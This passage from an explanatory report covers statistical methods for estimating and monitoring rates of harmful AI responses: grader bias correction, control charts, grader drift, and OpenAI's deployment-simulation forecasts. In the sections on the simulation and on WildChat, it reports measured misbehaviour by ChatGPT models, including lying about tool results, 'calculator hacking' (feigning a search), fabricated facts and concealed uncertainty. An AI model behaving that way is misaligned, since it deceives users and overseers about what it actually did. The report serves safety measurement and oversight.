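These results may not hold when harm is as rare as it is in the support assistant's responses. The lowest prevalence in the main simulations was 10%, 50 times the assistant's 0.2%. At 0.2%, a sample of 200 human labels would usually contain no harmful responses, and neither method could then estimate the grader's sensitivity.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason: it lets an operator reuse old labels. Suppose the 10,000 human labels date from a month when prevalence was 0.4%, and it has since fallen to 0.2%. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.2% on average. Prediction-powered inference gives about 0.23%, and PPI++ gives a little over 0.3% because it relies more on the human labels, which come from the earlier month. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who assume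 that the labelled responses are a random sample of the traffic being measured and leave changes in prevalence to future work.

However, a grader's error rates may change too. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured a grader's error rates on one model's answers and applied them to another's. The test compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the grader, the Rogan–Gladen estimate put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind.

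The grader was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies any error. PPI++, with fresh labels for each model, got the direction right but put Gemma 3 about 15 points ahead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points still missed the true difference. Fiedler concludes that researchers with a grader this poor should weaken their claim rather than look for the method with the most favourable result.

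The retailer's choice of method depends mainly on how recent its human labels are. If reviewers label a new random sample each period, PPI++ makes the best use of those labels. If the labels are old, Rogan–Gladen is safer when only the amount of harm has changed, but the retailer needs some new labels to check that the grader's error rates still hold. If it has no grader, or a bad one, it can just count the harmful responses in the sample.

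The passed-harm rate is still hard to estimate with these methods. The grader example covers all generated responses, of which about 20 in 10,000 are harmful. Among passed responses, only about 4 in 10,000 are harmful, and no correction can get much information from so few harmful responses.

### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of several rare events on ChatGPT, in the same post that described its clinicians' ratings.

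| Sign in the user's messages | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent (users), or suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These percentages describe people in possible distress, not harmful responses, and one person may be counted in more than one row. The two suicide figures can't be calculated from each other, because the user figure counts only explicit signs while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

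The Australian Psychological Society converted the first two user figures into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. Those head counts look more exact than the percentages behind them. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change substantially as its definitions, methods and users changed. It also said that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the results because such conversations are so rare.

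In a footnote, OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a detector flags 0.15% of users and catches 80% of real cases. By the Rogan–Gladen formula, the true rate is about 0.06%, or 500,000 people, if the detector's specificity is 99.9%, and about 0.18%, or 1.4 million, if it is 99.99%. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether it corrected its figures for detection errors, and it gives no error rates, sample size or uncertainty interval for them.

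The same post also makes a claim about the model's responses, which is closer to what the retailer wants to know. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced the rate of responses falling short of its standards in these areas by 65–80%, but it did not give the rate before or after. A fall from 10% to 3% and a fall from 1% to 0.3% are both reductions of 70%, but the remaining rate is ten times as high in the first case.

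OpenAI's test results don't show how often the model responds badly in average traffic. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model's responses met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and says that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Multiplying the other 9% by the 0.05% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts would therefore give a meaningless number.

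OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. At the October percentages, at least 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and at least 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning, but the percentages may have changed as the user base grew. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in its tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gave no new estimate of how common such conversations are.

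According to OpenAI, its newer models were roughly 99% compliant with its safety policies in simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report). Like the May figures, these come from tests, not live traffic.

Tests by outsiders don't provide a rate either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen test accounts and found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late or not at all when the conversation turned to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, but Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked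 for long enough. Whoever is right, a test this small can show that a failure happens but not how many families it affects. Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the lack of public knowledge on the companies' deliberate secrecy in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*.

OpenAI could make its estimates much easier to check without releasing any conversations. For each estimate, it could publish the same counts as in the grader example: how many users or messages the detector examined, how many it flagged, how many of those were reviewed by people, how many the reviewers confirmed, and how many more they found among the unflagged ones. With those counts and an account of how OpenAI drew the samples, anyone could calculate the rate and its interval. Outsiders would also need to know the dates, the written definitions, and whether the reviewers could see the detector's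 decision.

Under Fiedler's checklist for reporting graders' results, the publisher should also state whether it corrected the figure, how it did so, and which kinds of uncertainty the interval covers. The last item matters here because OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about the model's responses. If reviewers disagree as much about which users show signs of psychosis, an interval that covers only sampling error will be too narrow.

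The sample would have to be large. In a random sample of 10,000 users, a rate of 0.07% is about seven people, but finding seven is consistent with rates from 0.03% to 0.14%. Estimating the rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 270,000 users, which is presumably why OpenAI relies on automated detection.

Published counts would let outsiders check the arithmetic but not the labels. To check the labels, independent clinicians would have to relabel a random sample of the conversations, including some that the detector hadn't flagged, using OpenAI's written definitions. OpenAI would need a legal basis and a secure way to show them these private messages.

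## Telling a real change in safety from a change in measurement

In its October 2025 post, OpenAI also warned that its future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". Any operator comparing two periods has the same problem. If the support assistant's estimated passed-harm rate rises from 0.04% in June to 0.06% in July, customers may be receiving more harmful responses, or the retailer may have switched to a stricter grader.

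### What can move a recorded rate

At least eight things can move a rate. The retailer can test for each one by holding the others still.

| What changed | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | A sale brings in many first-time customers | Compare rates within each customer group |
| Users' behaviour | People learn a phrase that gets past the input check | Run a fixed set of old requests; if the results match the old ones, the requests have changed and not the system |
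| Model | The vendor points an alias at a newer version | Send the same requests to both versions, or split live traffic between them |
| System prompt | An edit lets the assistant discuss repairs | Do the same with the old and new prompts |
| Guardrail threshold | The retailer lowers it from 0.70 to 0.60 | Apply both thresholds to the same stored scores |
| Written policy | Dangerous repair advice now counts as harmful | Relabel a sample of old responses under the new policy |
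| Grader | The retailer installs a newer model | Regrade old responses with the new grader |
| Logging coverage | Streamed replies stop reaching the log | Compare the log with the gateway's count |

A change in traffic, behaviour, model, system prompt or threshold can affect what customers receive. A new grader or a gap in the log changes only the retailer's figures. A new written policy also changes only the figures, unless the guardrail starts to enforce it.

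The version fields in the outcome records show where to start looking. If the block rate jumped at 10:00 on Tuesday and the model's version changed at 09:58, the retailer should test the new model first. The timing doesn't prove that the new model caused the jump, though, because someone might have posted a trick for fooling the assistant that same morning.

Replaying old requests is safe and quick, but it can't show how customers would react to the new answers. To measure that, the retailer can run both versions at once and randomly assign customers to one or the other. Both versions then run on the same week's traffic, with the same guardrail and grader. The retailer should assign versions by customer rather than by request, because someone who gets a bad answer from one version may ask again and get the other. Shadow mode lets the retailer test a new check on the same traffic without affecting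 customers.

These checks get harder when two things change on the same day. If the retailer installs a new model and a new system prompt together, it has to replay the old requests with all four combinations of old and new versions. It might get 200 harmful responses per 100,000 with both old versions, 200 after changing either one alone, and 300 after changing both. The increase would then come from the combination, and separate tests of the new model and the new prompt would not have revealed it.

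### A rate that rises while every group improves

Suppose another company's assistant sends half of its responses to consumers and half to business customers. The company then launches a popular phone app, and the share going to consumers rises to four fifths.

| | Share before | Block rate before | Share after | Block rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 50% | 1.0% | 80% | 0.9% |
| Business customers | 50% | 0.20% | 20% | 0.18% |
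| Everyone | 100% | 0.60% | 100% | 0.756% |

The block rate fell by a tenth in both groups, but the overall rate rose by about a quarter because consumers, who have the higher block rate, now make up more of the traffic. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

To separate the two effects, the company can apply the new block rates to the old mix of customers. This gives 0.5 × 0.9% + 0.5 × 0.18% = 0.54%. The falling rates therefore lowered the total by 0.06 percentage points, and the change in customer mix raised it by about 0.22 points.

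The 0.54% total is the better guide to whether the system treats similar customers differently than before, while the 0.756% total is the share of responses the company now blocks. The same arithmetic applies to the passed-harm rate. If consumers' chats produce more harmful responses, a growing consumer share exposes more people to harm, even though neither the model nor the guardrail has got worse.

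The adjustment works only for groups the company records. If consumers have also moved from asking about headphones to asking about batteries, the consumer rate will shift for the same reason the total did. The company can break the rates down by topic as well, but each extra division leaves fewer harmful responses in each group.

Looking only at the overall figure can also hide a real decline. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild drop in quality in one topic. A monitor that tracked the average across topics never detected the drop at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked each topic separately could detect it at the same rates.

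### When the grader changes

Suppose the retailer installs a new grader on 1 July. The old grader flagged 0.50% of June's responses as harmful, and the new one flags 0.70% of July's. The retailer regrades June's responses with the new grader, which flags 0.68% of them. Almost all of the rise therefore came from the grader, leaving 0.02 percentage points to explain. This check needs June's text, so a retailer that deletes text after 14 days has to regrade it before then.

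The totals alone can be misleading. The two graders might each flag 1,000 of the same 200,000 responses but have only 600 flagged responses in common. Their flag rates would be identical, even though they disagree about 800 responses. Reviewers should read a sample of those 800 before the retailer relies on the new grader.

A newer grader can be more lenient than the one it replaces, though people often assume it will be stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 seemed slightly stricter than Gemma 3 on average, but it scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher.

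Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have thought the grader was working.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the new grader is uniformly stricter or more lenient, the operator can adjust its scores. If it ranks items differently, no adjustment to the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the operator has to rescore the old items or keep the old grader. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the operator shouldn't use it.

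They suggest running about 200 grading calls on a fixed set of examples to find out which of these applies before the new grader scores anything important. When they tried this on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the newer model was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the fixed set, while the difference on a larger pool of proposals was 0.73. The small set revealed the change but did not measure it accurately. The study concerns scores for research proposals, so the retailer would have to repeat the test on its own responses and safety policy.

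A change in the software around a grader can have the same effect as a new grader. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts auditability as part of a grader's reliability, including whether the software could read each of the grader's answers and what it did when it couldn't. If the retailer's software treats an unreadable answer as "harmless", a new grader that often ignores the required format will make the assistant appear to have become safer.

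Li describes a way to monitor a grader continuously for changes. The operator keeps a fixed set of human-labelled responses and has the current grader rescore them repeatedly. Because the responses and labels stay the same, any shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the labels can only come from the grader.

To distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the product, the fixed set of labelled responses has to be large enough, and the grader has to rescore it often enough. Li made a grader harsher and left the product unchanged. With 50 labelled responses and one rescored for every 20 items in the stream, the monitor wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 labelled responses and one rescored for every 5 items, it attributed the change to the grader in every run. On a second dataset, the larger set reduced the number of wrong verdicts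 from 58 to 5.

Li also replaced one Gemini model with a slightly more lenient one. The smaller set detected the switch in 7% of runs on both datasets, while the larger set detected it in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other.

A fixed set can miss problems with a grader because an unchanged grader can become less accurate when the traffic changes. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed grader that stops agreeing with the intended human policy as users, policies or cases change. For example, if the retailer starts selling electric scooters, the grader may not recognise dangerous advice about their batteries, even though it still grades last year's laptop questions as accurately as before. The retailer therefore needs a fixed set to detect changes in the grader and newly labelled responses to detect changes in what the grader has to judge.

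### Small changes in blocks and large changes in harm

Rates vary by chance even when the measurement stays the same. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real change of a given size. The retailer has so much power to detect changes in blocks that it will pick up changes too small to matter, but it has far too little power to detect changes in harm.

Chance moves the weekly block count by only about 81, so the three-standard-deviation alarm described earlier goes off when blocks rise by 3.7%. A rise of 5%, to about 6,920, would usually trigger it. More people asking innocent questions about overheating laptops during a hot week could cause such a rise.

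For harm, the position is reversed. Zhang and Yang use a standard rule for the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the power.) For two rare rates, p₁ and p₂, with n labelled responses in each period, this gives approximately

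n = 2.8² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

If the passed-harm rate doubles from 0.04% to 0.08%, n is 7.84 × 0.0012 / 0.0004², or about 58,800 labelled responses in each period. Reviewers would find about 24 harmful responses in the first period and 47 in the second. At two minutes a response, labelling each period's sample would take one person about 1,960 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The double labelling described earlier would take twice as long.

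An improvement is even harder to demonstrate. To detect a fall from 0.04% to 0.02%, the retailer would need about 117,600 labels in each period, because there are fewer harmful responses to count.

With the more affordable 10,000 labels in each period, the retailer could reliably detect only a roughly fourfold rise in harm. It would notice a doubling about one time in five. If the retailer reports "no significant change" in harm, it should also state how large a change the sample could have detected.

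### Control charts

Factories and hospitals use control charts to decide which changes in a rate deserve attention. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process, from special-cause variation, a sign that something has changed. A control chart plots the rate over time. Its centre line marks the average, and its limits lie three standard deviations above and below. A point outside the limits prompts an investigation.

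For a proportion, the simplest version is the p-chart. If p̄ is the average rate and n is the number of items in the period, the limits are

p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

For the support assistant, this gives limits of 0.635% and 0.683%. The formula assumes that each response is blocked independently and with the same probability every week, which is unrealistic because product launches, school holidays and the weather all affect what customers ask. When n is a million, the limits are so close together that the rates in ordinary weeks will fall outside them.

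*Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes the statistician Laney's correction for this, which widens the limits according to how much the rate moves from one period to the next. The calculation is simple if the number of responses is constant. Suppose the retailer's weekly blocks typically differ by 450 from the week before. Dividing 450 by 1.128, a constant that converts average differences into standard deviations, gives about 400, five times the 81 that chance alone would produce. The new limits are three times 400 on either side of 6,590, or roughly 5,390 to 7,790 blocks.

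The correction makes a large difference. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares 41 hospitals using national audit data. Several hospitals appeared to be outliers before a correction for extra variation of this kind, but only two did afterwards, one with worse results than expected and one with better.

But wider limits also make the block count a weaker early warning. Harmful responses would have to rise by about 1,500 a week, or 75%, before the expected count reached the new limit, compared with about 300 a week for the old one.

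The limits should also allow for the volume of traffic. Anhøj and colleagues give an example from a clinic for children with diabetes, where average blood sugar appeared abnormally high in April 2020. Denmark was in lockdown and the clinic saw far fewer patients than usual, so the average was less reliable. Once the limits took the number of patients into account, the April average fell inside them. A retailer that breaks its block rate down by language would have the same problem in a week with few Polish-speaking customers.

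According to Anhøj and colleagues, the limits are less reliable when they rest on fewer than about 20 to 25 points, and these charts detect small or gradual changes poorly. If the retailer changes its model every two months and starts a new baseline each time, it will never have enough weekly points. It could use daily points, but weekends may differ from weekdays, so it would need to compare Mondays with Mondays or adjust for the day of the week.

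### The cost of repeated looks

Each new point on a chart is another chance for a false alarm. If a stable process follows a normal distribution, about 0.27% of its points, or one in 370 on average, fall outside limits of three standard deviations. A chart with one point a week would therefore give a false alarm about once every seven years. If the retailer has 50 weekly charts for different rules and customer groups, it will get a false alarm about every seven weeks.

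False alarms become a nuisance at higher sampling rates. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that samples 30 points an hour, where ordinary control charts would produce one false alarm every 12.3 hours of production. The paper concludes that these alarms would stop the line far too often.

The problem is worse if the retailer runs a 5% significance test every time new data arrive. With 13 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. Li tested a common version of this practice, which compares a rolling window of recent scores with a baseline after every observation. This method raised false alarms in 75% of the simulated streams where nothing had changed, and in 67% on the second dataset.

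Li's alternative is an e-process, which works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each observation, bets part of it that the average has moved. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks. Li's monitor used a stricter threshold because it tracked several measures at once. It raised false alarms in about 3% of the unchanged streams.

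The e-process takes time to detect small changes. In the test with the more lenient Gemini model, it took about 500 items to raise an alarm. A team that prefers simpler methods can decide in advance how often it will test and divide the 5% among the tests, but this also makes each test less sensitive.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most thorough published attempt to separate the effect of a new model from everything else comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed old conversations through new ChatGPT models to try to forecast how often the models would misbehave.

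Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded these replies under fixed instructions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, unsafe help with self-harm, and lying about the results of a tool. The share of flagged replies was their forecast. After each release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

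The study covered four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers registered their tests for GPT-5.4 before its release. They improved the simulation and updated the forecasts after release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

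| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts, with the largest errors about ten times as big. The method correctly forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast, and assuming no change from the old rate of 11.0 would have been much closer.

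Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which models had misbehaved. In only 13 cases did the real rate of a kind of prohibited content change at least 1.5-fold between models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the hard prompts' six failures concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of the prompts on that topic, so they could not show a direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. The simulation was probably better at predicting direction, but by less than the margin in the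 headline figures.

The simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. In the main preregistered test, which covered all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in 11 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This limits its value as a forecast, because nobody knows before release which categories will change.

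In a second preregistered test, the simulation's estimates were more accurate than those from the hard prompts (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not count as confirmatory.

They also looked for the source of the errors with two comparisons that the retailer could copy. First, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation or chance. Then they compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users with its replies to GPT-5.2's users, which showed the effect of a change in conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without simulation error, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

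For an AI agent, the simulation also has to imitate the agent's tools, since a replay that actually sent emails or deleted files could cause the harm it was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using a language model to simulate the tools' responses. A second model then had to distinguish the simulated sessions from the real ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could use the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services.

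For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though the largest changes tended to occur between models. Some of the variation under one model may have come from updates to the system prompt rather than chance or changes in traffic. Still, one week of data from before a release and one from after it would often be too little to show which model misbehaved more.

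### What the realised rate measures

Williams and colleagues call the rate after release the "realized" rate, but it also comes from a grader. Suppose the true rate of harassment is 120 per 100,000 and the grader misses half the cases in both the simulation and the real conversations. The forecast and the realized rate will both be 60 per 100,000, and the forecast will seem perfect. The comparison tests whether the simulation predicts what the grader will later flag, not how often the model misbehaves.

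Using the same grader throughout removes only one source of false changes in measured safety. If a new model writes abuse more subtly, the grader may miss more of it. The forecast and the realised rate would then both fall, and the model would look safer. Fiedler's test, described earlier, showed that a grader can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. To rule out such a difference, reviewers would have to label samples of both models' replies, including replies that the grader didn't flag.

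The realised rate also covers only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from other companies' applications, and conversations with attached files. People may behave differently in a temporary chat, so the rates may not apply there.

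OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The team's automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is the only new kind they know of in the period, so this one case is little evidence of how many others the search would miss.

### Replaying public conversations

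Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations. They graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the rates with those from private traffic.

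The public conversations gave rough estimates of the real rates, with 95% of the estimates within a factor of about 11. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models from best to worst in each category on each kind of data, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. In a similar test on three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

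The estimates' errors were about 37 times as large in six categories of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks as in the other categories. WildChat contains little of this kind of use, and about two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to look for harassment in ordinary chat but would learn little from it about an agent that edits files.

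Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which some graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

A sample of 100,000 replies can also miss rare failures. By the rule of three, a failure must occur in about 0.003% of replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

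Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, checked the public estimates against the company's own traffic, using the same model to grade both sets of replies. Their study shows that outsiders could get useful estimates from public data, but outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison with private traffic. Any mistakes the grader makes on both sets would also make the two sets of rates agree more closely than they should.

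They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking judging whether each reply was misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they repeated the test with o3 as the grader, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and might share the same preference. A better check would use a grader from another company and human labels for a sample of the replies.
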